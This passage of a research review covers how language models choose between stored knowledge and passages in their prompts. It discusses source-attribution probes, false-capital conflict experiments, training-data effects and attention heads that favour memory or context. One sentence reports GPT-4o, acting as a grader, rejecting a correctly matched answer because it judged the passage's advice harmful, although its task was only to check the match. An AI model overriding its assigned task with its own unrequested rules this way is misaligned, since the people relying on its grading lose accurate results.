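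The knowledge test is deliberately lenient. If a model knows an entity but fails the test, the name stays in the passage, and the model can get the answer from either memory or the passage. If a model passes without knowing the entity, the name is withheld and the model has neither source. Boer and colleagues consider this second mistake less harmful because the example cannot mix the two sources. Even a lenient test must miss some known entities, since models can store facts that they hardly ever produce.

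### A probe that weights the layers

The entity-aware probe follows one chosen entity through the layers, but the AttriWiki probe gives a single verdict on the answer. It also avoids choosing one layer in advance. It has one trainable number θ for each layer and converts these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

α = softmax(θ)

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

p = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Here h₁ to h_L are the hidden states at one token in layers 1 to L, each rescaled to length 1. The vector h̄ is their weighted average, and p is the estimated probability that the model recalled the answer. Training adjusts θ, w and b together. For Llama, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, they total 4,129 parameters.

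Boer and colleagues compared this layer-weighted linear probe with a linear probe on the last layer alone and with a nonlinear probe that passes the weighted average through a small network of about 262,000 parameters. The training and test examples came from different articles. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recalled and copied answers.

| Position and model | Last layer, linear | Layer-weighted, linear | Layer-weighted, nonlinear |
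|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token, Llama | 0.841 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| First generated token, Mistral | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| First generated token, Qwen | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Last token of the entity, Llama | 0.854 | 0.947 | 0.954 |
| Last token of the entity, Mistral | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Last token of the entity, Qwen | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

Using all the layers helped more than making the probe nonlinear. At the first generated token, the linear probe gave the most weight to layer 16 in Llama, 19 in Mistral and 21 in Qwen, which has only 28 layers. At the last token of the entity, the weights peaked earlier, at layers 14, 14 and 18.

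Every probe scored higher at the last token of the entity, when the model has written the whole name and attention can compare it with any earlier copy in the prompt. But a probe at the first generated token can be read before the model finishes its answer. It also works for wrong answers, because it doesn't require the answer to contain an expected name. Boer and colleagues used the first generated token for most of their further tests.

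### What the text alone gives away

Two classifiers that saw only the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68. One used counts of words and word pairs, and the other used representations from DeBERTa, a separate language model. Passages with copied answers contained more words and phrases such as "towns" and "born in", while those with recalled answers contained more general words such as "countries". The probes scored far higher, so these differences in wording explain only part of their success.

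This baseline has two weaknesses. The DeBERTa classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each prompt, so it could miss the closing cue in a long passage. More importantly, neither classifier was given the model's answer. A program that searched the prompt for the answer would get almost every label right, because Boer and colleagues created the labels by deleting some names and leaving others. Attention heads could do the same search inside the model, and a probe might detect only its result.

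Another weakness is that the training and test data are split by article rather than by entity, so a common entity such as the United Kingdom could appear in both. A probe at the last token of the name could then learn that the model usually recalls this entity, much as a probe can memorise a label for each country.

### Other questions and the earlier benchmark

The layer-weighted linear probe also worked well on two other question sets without further training. SQuAD pairs questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers, and Boer and colleagues kept only questions that the model had failed to answer without the passage. The probe classed 94% to 99.7% of these answers as copied. WebQuestions has no passages, and the probe classed 97% to 99.9% of its answers as recalled. "Recalled" here includes wrong guesses, since they don't come from the prompt either.

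These two results are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because one set always has a passage and the other never does. A probe that detected only whether a passage was present would score 100% on both.

The conflicts from Tighidet and colleagues are a harder test because every prompt has the same form. Boer and colleagues compared their AttriWiki probe with the earlier method's best layer, separately for each group of relations. In Llama, the AttriWiki probe averaged about 0.76 and the earlier probe about 0.63, weighted by the number of examples in each group. The AttriWiki probe was ahead in all three models on geographic facts, by far the largest group. On facts about companies and their products, it scored 0.63 in Qwen, compared with 0.76 for the earlier probe, and both probes scored below 0.4 in Mistral. Giving every example the same label would score 0.33 on a balanced set.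 Boer and colleagues attribute the weak results on this group to AttriWiki containing almost no facts about who owns a product.

A probe trained without contradictions can therefore classify answers to contradictory prompts fairly well, which is good evidence that the signal does not depend on conflict. It is less clear that the withheld entities explain the difference in results between the two methods, because the AttriWiki probe also combines all the layers, while the earlier one uses only one.

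The conflict benchmark can't rule out the search shortcut either, because the prompt contains the model's answer when it is "London" but not when it is "Warsaw".

### The decoy test

Boer and colleagues altered the SQuAD passages to test whether the probe merely searches them for the answer. In the decoy test, the passage contains the correct answer word for word but is otherwise unrelated to the question, so nothing in the prompt indicates that it is the answer. For a question about Poland's capital, the passage might mention a concert in Warsaw.

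In Llama, the only model in this test, the linear probe scored 0.72 and the nonlinear probe 0.54. Boer and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear probe had learned to rely on repeated names. This was not apparent from its AttriWiki scores, which were slightly higher than the linear probe's.

Two more tests used facts that the models could recall. In one, the passage was unrelated to the question, and the linear probe classed 92% of the answers as recalled. In the other, the passage contained the answer, so the models could either recall it or copy it, and the probe classed 87.1% of the answers as copied.

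The table compares these results with what three simpler detectors would output. It is based on the assumption that the model could answer the decoy questions from memory, like the others, so "recalled" is always the right label in the decoy test.

| Passage | Linear probe: recalled | Detects only the answer's words | Detects only whether the model knows the fact | Detects only whether the passage answers the question |
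|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated, with the answer's words | 72% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers the question | 13% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A probe that only detected the answer's words in the prompt would class every decoy answer as copied and, on these assumptions, score 0 on the decoys. The linear probe must therefore do more than that, and the nonlinear probe's 0.54 is not quite the total failure that "near random" implies. A probe that only detected stored facts would class every answer as recalled, which the last row contradicts. A simple mixture of the two can't easily explain the results either, because the probe's classifications differ sharply between the second and third rows, even though in both the model has stored the fact and the prompt contains the answer's words.

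Adding the answer's words to an unrelated passage still seems to have changed about 20 verdicts in 100, although the two figures may not come from the same model. The probe may respond partly to repetition, or these decoys may have changed what the model did. Having "Warsaw" in the context could make the model more likely to output it, in which case "copied" would sometimes be correct. Boer and colleagues chose the passages at random and did not check that they were irrelevant, so a few may have helped to answer the question.

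### Known entities differ from unknown ones

In AttriWiki, every recalled answer is an entity the model named from memory, and every copied answer is one it failed to name. A probe can therefore score well by detecting which entities are familiar to the model. In Llama 3.1 8B and other models, Ferrando and colleagues found features that detect familiar entities at the last token of a name, which is also where the AttriWiki probes did best.

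Reading the first generated token does not remove the problem. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions in Arabic and English about facts from Arabic Wikipedia, without giving them any passages. They sampled eight answers to each question and compared facts the model got right at least three-quarters of the time with facts it got wrong all eight times. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.953. Predicting from question length or topic popularity gave an AUC of at most 0.60.

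Aijaz and colleagues got their best accuracy at layer 16, which is also the layer the AttriWiki probe weighted most at the first generated token. But they found that accuracy changed little across the later layers, so the match is only weak evidence that both probes detect the same thing.

In the test with two sources, the probe classed most answers about known facts as copied when the passage supplied them, so it doesn't rely on familiarity alone. But familiarity may partly account for its scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on AttriWiki. In that dataset, the name is deleted for known facts and visible for unknown ones, so the scores can't show how much each difference contributes.

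Nobody would know how to label the examples under the obvious remedy, which is to train on known entities with their names left in the passage, because the model could either recall the answer or copy it. An experimenter could replace the name in the passage and see whether the answer changes, but that would create the kind of conflict that Boer and colleagues set out to avoid.

### A source that is available and a source in use

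The last column of the decoy table fits the results best. A probe that detected whether the passage answers the question would nearly match the AttriWiki probe's verdicts in all three tests. If a passage states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and the model answers "Warsaw", the verdict "copied" may mean that the model used the passage, or only that it could have. The 87.1% figure doesn't show which, because it came from the probe and there was no independent record of the source. A probe would be most useful in cases like this, since a search for the answer's words can't separate the sources when memory and the passage give the same answer. Trinh and colleagues found that deleting passages and checking whether the answer changes works no better here.

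In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked models where their answers came from. Given the document "The capital of France is Paris", a model answers "Paris" and reports that it used the document. Given "Snow melted slowly on the hills", it also answers "Paris" but reports that it used its own knowledge. Because the question and answer are identical, the researchers could swap the hidden computation behind them between the two cases.

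For each token it reads, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which attention heads use at later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues edited this store after the model had answered and before they asked about the source:

- Deleting the document's entries, or replacing them with those of another document, never changed the report in any of the four models.
- Copying the entries for the question and answer from the other run changed every report to match that run, although the model's own document stayed in place.

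The model's report therefore depends on information it stored at the question and answer tokens while answering, not on rereading the document. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model uses the information. In the two smaller models, the researchers also found a direction in the value vectors that reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Applying this direction while the model was still answering a prompt with a conflict sometimes changed which source the answer came from, though the effect was weaker and depended on the instructions.

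Even so, they leave open whether this information records that evidence was available, that the model used that evidence, or both. They found the direction by comparing documents that supported the answer with documents that did not, which differ in both respects. A further comparison that kept the document the same also produced a direction that changed reports, but they do not regard it as a pure signal of use.

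Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, reached a similar limit from another direction. They gave models passages that were either probably in the training data or too recent to be there, and measured how each passage changed the hidden state compared with a run without it. At each layer they reduced the change to one number:

shift = (h with passage − h without passage) · v

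These changes vary most along the direction v. A classifier that combined the shifts with a few measures of the output separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95 in nine models, while methods based on the passage's probability reached at most 0.60. Matching the passages by topic made little difference in the three models tested this way, though the groups still differed in date. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not establish the source of any single answer. A model trained on a passage may be able to answer from memory but still read the answer from the prompt.

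### Wrong sources and wrong answers

Boer and colleagues also tested whether answers from the wrong source are more often false. They used questions with a known fact and an unrelated passage, where the model should recall the answer, and questions with an unknown fact and a relevant passage, where it should copy. Errors were more common when the source the probe detected differed from the required one, a link far too strong to be due to chance. Relying on an unrelated passage raised the error rate by up to about 70%, and relying on memory when the answer was in the passage raised it by about 30%.

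These increases are relative, so if 20% of answers from the right source were wrong, a 70% increase would mean that 34% of answers from the wrong source were wrong. The result is also a correlation, and the probe makes some errors. If the probe partly detects how well the model knows a fact, it will tend to classify answers about poorly known facts as copied, and the model makes more errors on those facts whatever source it uses. Changing the source inside the model and measuring the error rate would show whether using the wrong source itself causes errors.

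A warning about an answer's source could still be useful. Boer and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal held liable after its chatbot wrongly said customers could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. If a probe had classed that answer as recalled, the airline would have had a reason to check it against its own policy. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because it uses hidden states the model computes anyway. Adding Qwen to the study cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini usage, and preparing the data and hidden states takes up to ten hours per model on one graphics processor. However, each model needs its own probe, and the method has trouble with ordinary prose, where there is often no clear name to mark where an answer starts and ends.

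An answer drawn from the right source can still be wrong. Boer and colleagues report that many errors remained when the probe's output matched the required source. A model can copy the wrong name from a relevant passage or recall a false fact it learned in training, and even a perfect source probe would not flag either error.

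## False capitals: what models answer when the context contradicts memory

Researchers need source probes when the weights and the context could both supply an answer. In a substitution conflict, the answer usually shows which source the model used, so experimenters can count answers from memory without looking at hidden states. The counts vary widely. In one model, the share of answers from memory went from 0% to 95% when only the wording of the question changed.

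### Replacing the answer in a passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced entity substitution, in which a program takes a question and a passage that answers it, then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another name. In one passage, the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The program changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

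The replacement can be another answer of the same type, a name chosen because it is well known, or something absurd, such as the United Nations in place of Saint Peter. It can also be another name for the same entity, such as "Simon Peter", which creates no conflict and tests whether the edit alone affects the model.

Longpre and colleagues summarised the results with the memorization ratio:

M = p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

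Here p₀ is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and p₁ is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a model answers "Germany" 20 times in 100, "Taiwan" 50 times and something else 30 times, M is 20/70, or about 0.29. M excludes the other 30 answers, and such answers were common in this experiment.

The models were versions of T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. On questions from the fine-tuning data, the ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. But much of this memory came from the fine-tuning. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the fine-tuning questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. Adding passages with substituted answers to that data reduced the ratio on the fine-tuning questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

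Fine-tuning also helps explain an early disagreement. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets for a model trained to read many passages at once. Longpre and colleagues had trained theirs on one retrieved passage per question and found that less relevant training passages led to more answers from memory.

The tests included only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, but the model could have copied "Germany" from that passage. A low memorization ratio can therefore reflect missing knowledge, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes.

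### One false sentence and 31 models

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) put a false statement about a country's capital before a question asking for that capital. For example, one prompt states "The capital of Poland is London" and continues with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They combined 248 countries and territories with other capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

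Larger models gave the memorised capital more often. Models also gave it more often for countries that appeared often in the Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained. They were less likely to answer with the false capital when it was a frequently mentioned city, such as Beijing, than when it was an obscure one, such as Palikir.

This last result conflicts with the earlier study, where T5 adopted a substituted person's name more readily if the person was famous, at least on questions close to its fine-tuning data. The results may differ because Beijing is strongly linked to another country, whereas a famous person could plausibly be the answer to many questions.

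Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters: seven Pythia, four GPT-2, eleven Qwen3 and nine Ministral-3. Some of the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models had only been pretrained, while others had also been post-trained to act as assistants or reasoning models.

The facts came from ParaConflict, a dataset that Li, Chen and Tong built for *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. Fouilhé and colleagues paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of the others and left out any pair that was true, which left 47,299 prompts. They also used five smaller sets of facts about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters, companies' founders, and countries' official languages.

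They scored the models in two ways. In the first, the model writes up to ten tokens, and a program looks for "Warsaw" or "London" in the text. The second compares the probabilities of the two names:

choice = whichever of "Warsaw" and "London" has the higher log P(name | prompt)

The second method always yields one of the two names, even if the model would have written something else. The two methods' estimates of how often models followed memory had a correlation of about 0.98 across models. The correlation was lower for how often models followed the context (0.73), mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer.

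### What the models knew without the false sentence

Fouilhé and colleagues measured baseline recall without the false statement by having models complete sentences such as "The capital of Poland is". Across all six relations, recall rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 64% in the pretrained Qwen3 models. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages, so a false capital in the context usually contradicted a fact these models could produce.

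The models scored better when the test compared the probabilities of the right answer and a random wrong one. For every relation, every model gave the right answer a higher probability at least half the time. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as evidence that even the small models tend to favour the correct entity, but guessing would also be right half the time, so only scores well above half support their interpretation.

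The baseline is also limited because it gives only an average for each relation, and the main results still include facts that a particular model could not recall. Another limit is that its prompt is an unfinished sentence, while the capitals experiment uses a question. A stricter test would first ask each model the same question without the false sentence, then keep only the facts it got right.

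### Larger models and famous countries

The table shows how often the models gave the memorised answer despite the false sentence, and how this varied with model size. The correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if larger models always gave more memorised answers than smaller ones.

| Relation | Memorised answers, average of 31 models | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 30% | 0.48 |
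| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company's founder | 7% | 0.81 |
| Country's official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| All relations | 24% | 0.53 |

The correlation was weakest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models recalled well, and strongest for authors and founders, where many small models lacked the facts. Part of the effect of size is therefore that larger models store more facts, which is little evidence of how they treat the facts they store.

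The rise was also uneven. In the Pythia family, the share of memorised capitals rose from about 4% at 160 million parameters to 39% at 1.4 billion and 64% at 2.8 billion, then fell to 34% at 6.9 billion before rising to 44% at 12 billion. Yu and colleagues tested no models larger than 2.8 billion, where the share peaked, so the trend looked steadier in their data.

To test the effect of fame, Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how common each country's name is in web pages, news and Wikipedia. They counted a model as supporting the 2023 finding if fame and memorised answers had a correlation of at least 0.3 and the most common tenth of names drew memorised answers at least five percentage points more often than the rarest tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions, including six of the seven Pythia models but only three of the nine Ministral-3 models.

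In Pythia 12B, memorised answers rose from 11% for the rarest names to 75% for the most common. In Qwen3-14B, they stayed between 0.3% and 2.4%. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may firmly store facts about even rarely mentioned countries, or that their own estimate of fame may not match the text Qwen3 learned from. A simpler possibility is that Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer to this prompt too rarely for fame to have much effect. This cannot fully explain the flat results for Qwen3-32B, which gave the memorised answer 9% to 16% of the time.

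### Post-training pushes in both directions

On average over the six relations, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, the share was 20.9 points higher in the versions trained to follow instructions than in the pretrained versions, and 5.0 points lower in the reasoning versions. Individual comparisons varied more. On book authors, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B, while instruction training raised it by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 model of the same size.

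These figures may not describe how the assistants behave in normal use. To treat all models alike, Fouilhé and colleagues gave them plain text without the formatting that marks a user's message, and cut answers off after ten tokens. A reasoning model would normally write much more before answering.

### Longer passages, filler and small changes of wording

ParaConflict also contains fluent passages of about 120 tokens that elaborate on each false claim. Replacing the single false sentence with such a passage made all 31 models follow the context more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. GPT-2 medium, which already followed the context 94% of the time, rose by only 1 point, while the pretrained Qwen3 8B model rose from 39% to 97%.

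The longer passage adds both supporting detail and length. To separate their effects, Fouilhé and colleagues kept the single false sentence and inserted a paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, 128 tokens of this unrelated text raised the share of answers that followed the false sentence from 29% to 93%. When the paragraph came before the false sentence, the share was only 41%. If the model simply copied whatever came most recently, this second order would have given the higher share, because it puts the false capital closer to the question.

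Outside the Pythia family, the same paragraph had no consistent effect. It raised context-following by 22.8 points in one Ministral-3 reasoning model and lowered it by 38.8 points in the smallest pretrained Ministral-3 model. A coherent false passage is therefore the only addition that changed context-following in the same direction everywhere, and its length alone does not explain the effect.

Stating the false capital twice instead of once raised context-following in the Pythia models to between 85% and 97% at every size. Another edit changed the sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia 12B then chose the named city in 9% of prompts, down from 51%. Pythia 160M, the smallest model, chose it in 97%, compared with 96% without the "not", so it was repeating a city it had just read regardless of the sentence's meaning.

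The wording of the question mattered even more. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the original question with four unfinished sentences: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In their abstract, they give the largest effect as 80 points, which matches a test on the Pythia models alone. Across all 31 models, the largest effect was 95.0 points, in Qwen3-14B, which chose the memorised capital in 0.0% of prompts with the original question and 95.0% with "Of course". GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points.

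"Of course" may favour memory because people often use it to introduce common knowledge, but Fouilhé and colleagues do not settle which features of the wording matter. Qwen3-14B clearly had the capitals stored, but an experimenter who tried only the original question might have concluded that the false sentence always overrides the model's memory. The plain unfinished sentence gave 71% memorised answers, so it would be a better prompt for testing whether fame affects this model.

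### What the task calls for

Instructions can reverse a model's choice too. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five commercial and open models on 450 questions, such as who directed a given film. Each false document was one sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer in four conditions. The last two conditions used a sample of 100 questions.

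| Model | Document shown with the question | Document shown after the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The last column shows that Gemini could usually disregard a false document when told to, despite its results in the first column. That instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so the test does not separate the effect of the request from that of the warning.

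Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagree because they mixed these situations. The results on fame fit this argument. When Claude saw the document together with the question, Claude followed the document for 100% of the least famous subjects and 98.7% of the most famous. When Claude had already answered, it followed the document for 95.3% and 71.7%. An experimenter would therefore find that fame had almost no effect in the first design and a large effect in the second.

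The missing baseline is also a problem here. The five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, and the main comparisons include the questions they got wrong. In a related condition, the prompt reminded each model of its earlier answer. Llama then followed the document on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

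In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) used a stricter test for stored beliefs. They kept a question only if the model gave the same answer under several wordings and rejected the alternative. They then used the same facts in different tasks, including copying a sentence from a passage, answering only from the passage and answering only from memory.

The passages also varied in plausibility. If a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradicting passage gives the gravity of Mars as the cause, while an implausible one gives a dance party.

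When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its memory. The same model would therefore seem to rely too much on the passage in a study that used the first task, and too much on memory in a study that used the second. Copying a sentence, which needs little knowledge from memory or the passage, was hardly affected.

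GPT-5.2's 33.7% looks much worse than GPT-5.5's result in the table, where a false document changed only 6% of answers, but the two tests differ in more than the model. Sun and colleagues used questions with two or more acceptable answers in the source data, and their plausible passages supported a real alternative, which is harder to reject than a false claim about who directed a film.

This interference can also distort research that uses one language model to grade another. In a small check by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o judged whether answers matched an answer key based on a passage. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 among the humans. One passage contained absurd advice about treating toothache at home. GPT-4o rejected an answer that followed the passage because the advice was harmful, although its task was only to check the match.

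### How training data sets the balance

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how training might lead one model to follow a false sentence that another ignores. They trained small transformers on biographies of 50,000 invented people, much like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, and changed one property of the text at a time. At intervals, they tested whether a model could recall facts about these people, read facts about new people from a prompt, and choose between the two sources when a prompt contradicted what it had learned.

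If each person's facts appeared only once per document, the models learned to recall them but not to read facts from a prompt. If each document contained two differently worded biographies of the same person, the models learned both skills. They could predict the first biography only from memory, but they could also predict the second by looking back at the first. The earlier biography was always right in these models' training data, and when a prompt contradicted their memory, they followed the prompt even if they had learned the fact very well.

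Kim and colleagues then made 1% of the facts in the earlier biography wrong. As training continued, the models came to answer mostly from memory when it contradicted the text, since memory had become more reliable. But they also became worse at reading facts about new people, and their final accuracy on that task was 31.5%.

Making some people much more common than others in the training data raised this accuracy to 84.0%, presumably because the models still had to rely on the text for rare people. It also produced the effect of fame, in that the models came to answer from memory for the most common 5% of people but still followed the prompt for the rarest 5%. Without the occasional errors, models trained with unequal frequencies mostly followed the prompt, however well they had memorized a person's facts.

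For rarely mentioned people, the models sometimes recalled a fact correctly without a passage but followed a false passage when given one. A model that follows the context may therefore still have the fact stored, even if its choice between context and memory depends on how well it knows the fact.

Saved versions of Pythia from different stages of training showed a similar sequence. The models first learned to use the prompt, then increasingly preferred memory, and the shift was strongest in the largest models. This supports the account but does not prove that the same properties of the data caused the shift in Pythia, because Kim and colleagues could not vary its original training text.

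Further training could reverse the preference. Pythia 6.9B gave the memorised answer in 87% of conflicts before instruction tuning and in 18% afterwards. Olmo 7B's share fell from 55% to 21%. Kim and colleagues suggest that instruction data trains models to stay close to the context. The Ministral-3 models that moved the other way show that this does not always happen, and the effect probably depends on what the instruction data contains. In the small models, brief extra training on text with more or fewer errors shifted the balance in either direction.

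The 87% for Pythia 6.9B also contrasts with the 34% that Fouilhé and colleagues found for the same model on capitals. The two studies used different facts and prompts, so neither number is a fixed property of the model.

### Passages that are irrelevant or silent

A passage can suppress a stored fact without contradicting it. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a test called EchoQA to measure this. They first asked each model for facts and kept only those it answered correctly, which gave them a baseline for each fact that many conflict studies lack. They then asked multiple-choice questions with irrelevant passages and included "unknown" as a choice.

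Although the instructions were to combine the passages with the models' own knowledge, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time on a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 70B 55% and Qwen2 7B 81%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so only 6% of the time. When the instructions required the models to first state the relevant facts from memory, every rate fell below 5%. The models still had the facts available, but had answered "unknown" because the passage didn't contain the answer.

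Useful passages could have the same effect. Some EchoQA questions need one fact from the passage and one from memory. For example, a passage may state that an invented person was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of that person's planet. On the scientific questions of this kind, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time with no passage and 63% of the time with a passage that supplied one of the two facts. It almost never chose "unknown" when the prompt contained both.

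These models are now old, but newer tests find related problems. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports results for six models given prompts that supplied no facts. When told to answer only from the supplied facts, the models had an F1 score of 0.035. With a more permissive prompt, they scored 0.299 on the same questions. Anyone who measures a no-context baseline with the strict prompt would therefore greatly underestimate what the models know and overestimate how much a passage helps.

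*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models on questions they had already answered correctly without passages. Adding poorly matched passages lowered accuracy by 51 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 64 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Passages chosen to contain the answer also lowered accuracy, by 42 and 57 points respectively. Such passages should make the questions easier, so part of the drop may come from the test's exact-match grading.

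Models seem less swayed by irrelevant or contradictory passages when they know a fact well. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for improving the use of context, found that models with stronger memory of the facts coped better with irrelevant passages (a correlation of about 0.36) and followed contradictory ones less (−0.44). Strong memory therefore counts in a model's favor when the passage is irrelevant, but against it when the passage is contradictory and the test rewards following the context.

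*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that irrelevant text lowers the right answer's own output score, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The answer's probability therefore doesn't fall only because other words become more likely. Yet by the study's measure, the model still adds facts about the subject at the position of the subject's name, as it does without the irrelevant text. A probe there might therefore still find a fact that the model no longer gives in its answer.

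## How stored and stated answers compete inside the network

When a prompt gives Poland's capital as London, a model that has stored Warsaw answers with only one of the two names, and the answer does not show how the network selected it. Studies of hidden states offer three kinds of evidence about this process, which are easy to confuse. A probe may detect that the prompt contradicts the stored fact, a probe may predict which answer the model will give, or an intervention may switch the answer. Only the intervention can show what determines the answer.

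### Memory heads and context heads

The first attempts to switch the answer targeted attention heads. In their 2023 experiment with false capitals, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found that some heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the one in the prompt. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) built on this finding to explain how conflicts arise.

Researchers blocked attention from the final position to each part of the prompt in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using only capitals that the models could recall. Information from the question reached the final position first, and the competing answers arrived in the middle and late layers. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the true one more likely, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same false sentence made the true one less likely. The sentence "The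 capital of Poland is London" therefore supports both answers, because it contains "London", which the model can copy, and "Poland", from which it can recall Warsaw.

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads. Jin and colleagues ranked them by their importance for each answer and called the top 5% on each side memory heads and context heads. They suggested that the two groups play mutually exclusive roles, in which case switching off one group should settle the conflict. Their method, PH3, works as follows:

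1. The model reads the prompt with the false capital, and the experimenter saves the output of every head.
2. The model reads the same prompt with a placeholder instead of "London", and the experimenter saves the outputs again.
3. The experimenter repeats the first run with every head fixed at its saved output, except for one head, which gets its output from the second run. The change in the gap between the two answers measures how much this head favours the context.
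4. After scoring all heads, the experimenter sets the output of those that most hinder the desired source to zero.

A similar procedure scores attention heads for their role in answering from memory. Across eight models, PH3 raised the average share of questions about capitals answered from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Used in the other direction, it raised the average share answered from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using capitals also affected other relations, though often less. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the share of questions about official languages answered from memory rose from 42.2% to 74.4%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these heads may have other functions, and they did not test what else the models lost.

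### Heads that change roles

Li and colleagues tested whether attention heads keep the same role when the prompt changes. They mainly asked a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for capitals it could recall. Each question appeared alone, after one false sentence, or after a false paragraph from ParaConflict, such as one that calls Beijing the heart of France.

In one experiment, researchers set parts of the network to zero and measured the probability of the true capital. With no context, removing almost any layer's attention or MLP lowered this probability. After a false paragraph, removing almost any of them raised it. After a single false sentence, the effects were mixed. Only six of the 26 attention modules and one of the MLPs had a removal effect that favoured the true capital under all three prompts.

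Individual heads could reverse their effect too. The table shows how removing each of four heads changed the probabilities of the two answers.

| Head removed | False sentence: false capital | False sentence: true capital | False paragraph: false capital | False paragraph: true capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
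| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

After a false sentence, removing any of the four made the false capital more likely, so all four had been favouring memory. After a false paragraph, removing either of the last two made the false capital less likely, so these heads had been favouring the context. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although by the definition of Jin and colleagues they would start out as memory heads. The reversal is the same under either label.)

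Fouilhé and colleagues describe this as heads switching roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and they warn that intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably. But replacing a sentence with a persuasive paragraph is not a slight change, and the table covers only four heads in one model. It still refutes the claim that a head always serves the same source. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* reports separate routes for the sources, which could be compatible with this result if the sources use different heads within any one prompt but which heads each source uses changes between prompts.

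Removing many helpful heads together could also work worse than removing a few. After a false paragraph, the true capital had an average probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

### Running the model twice

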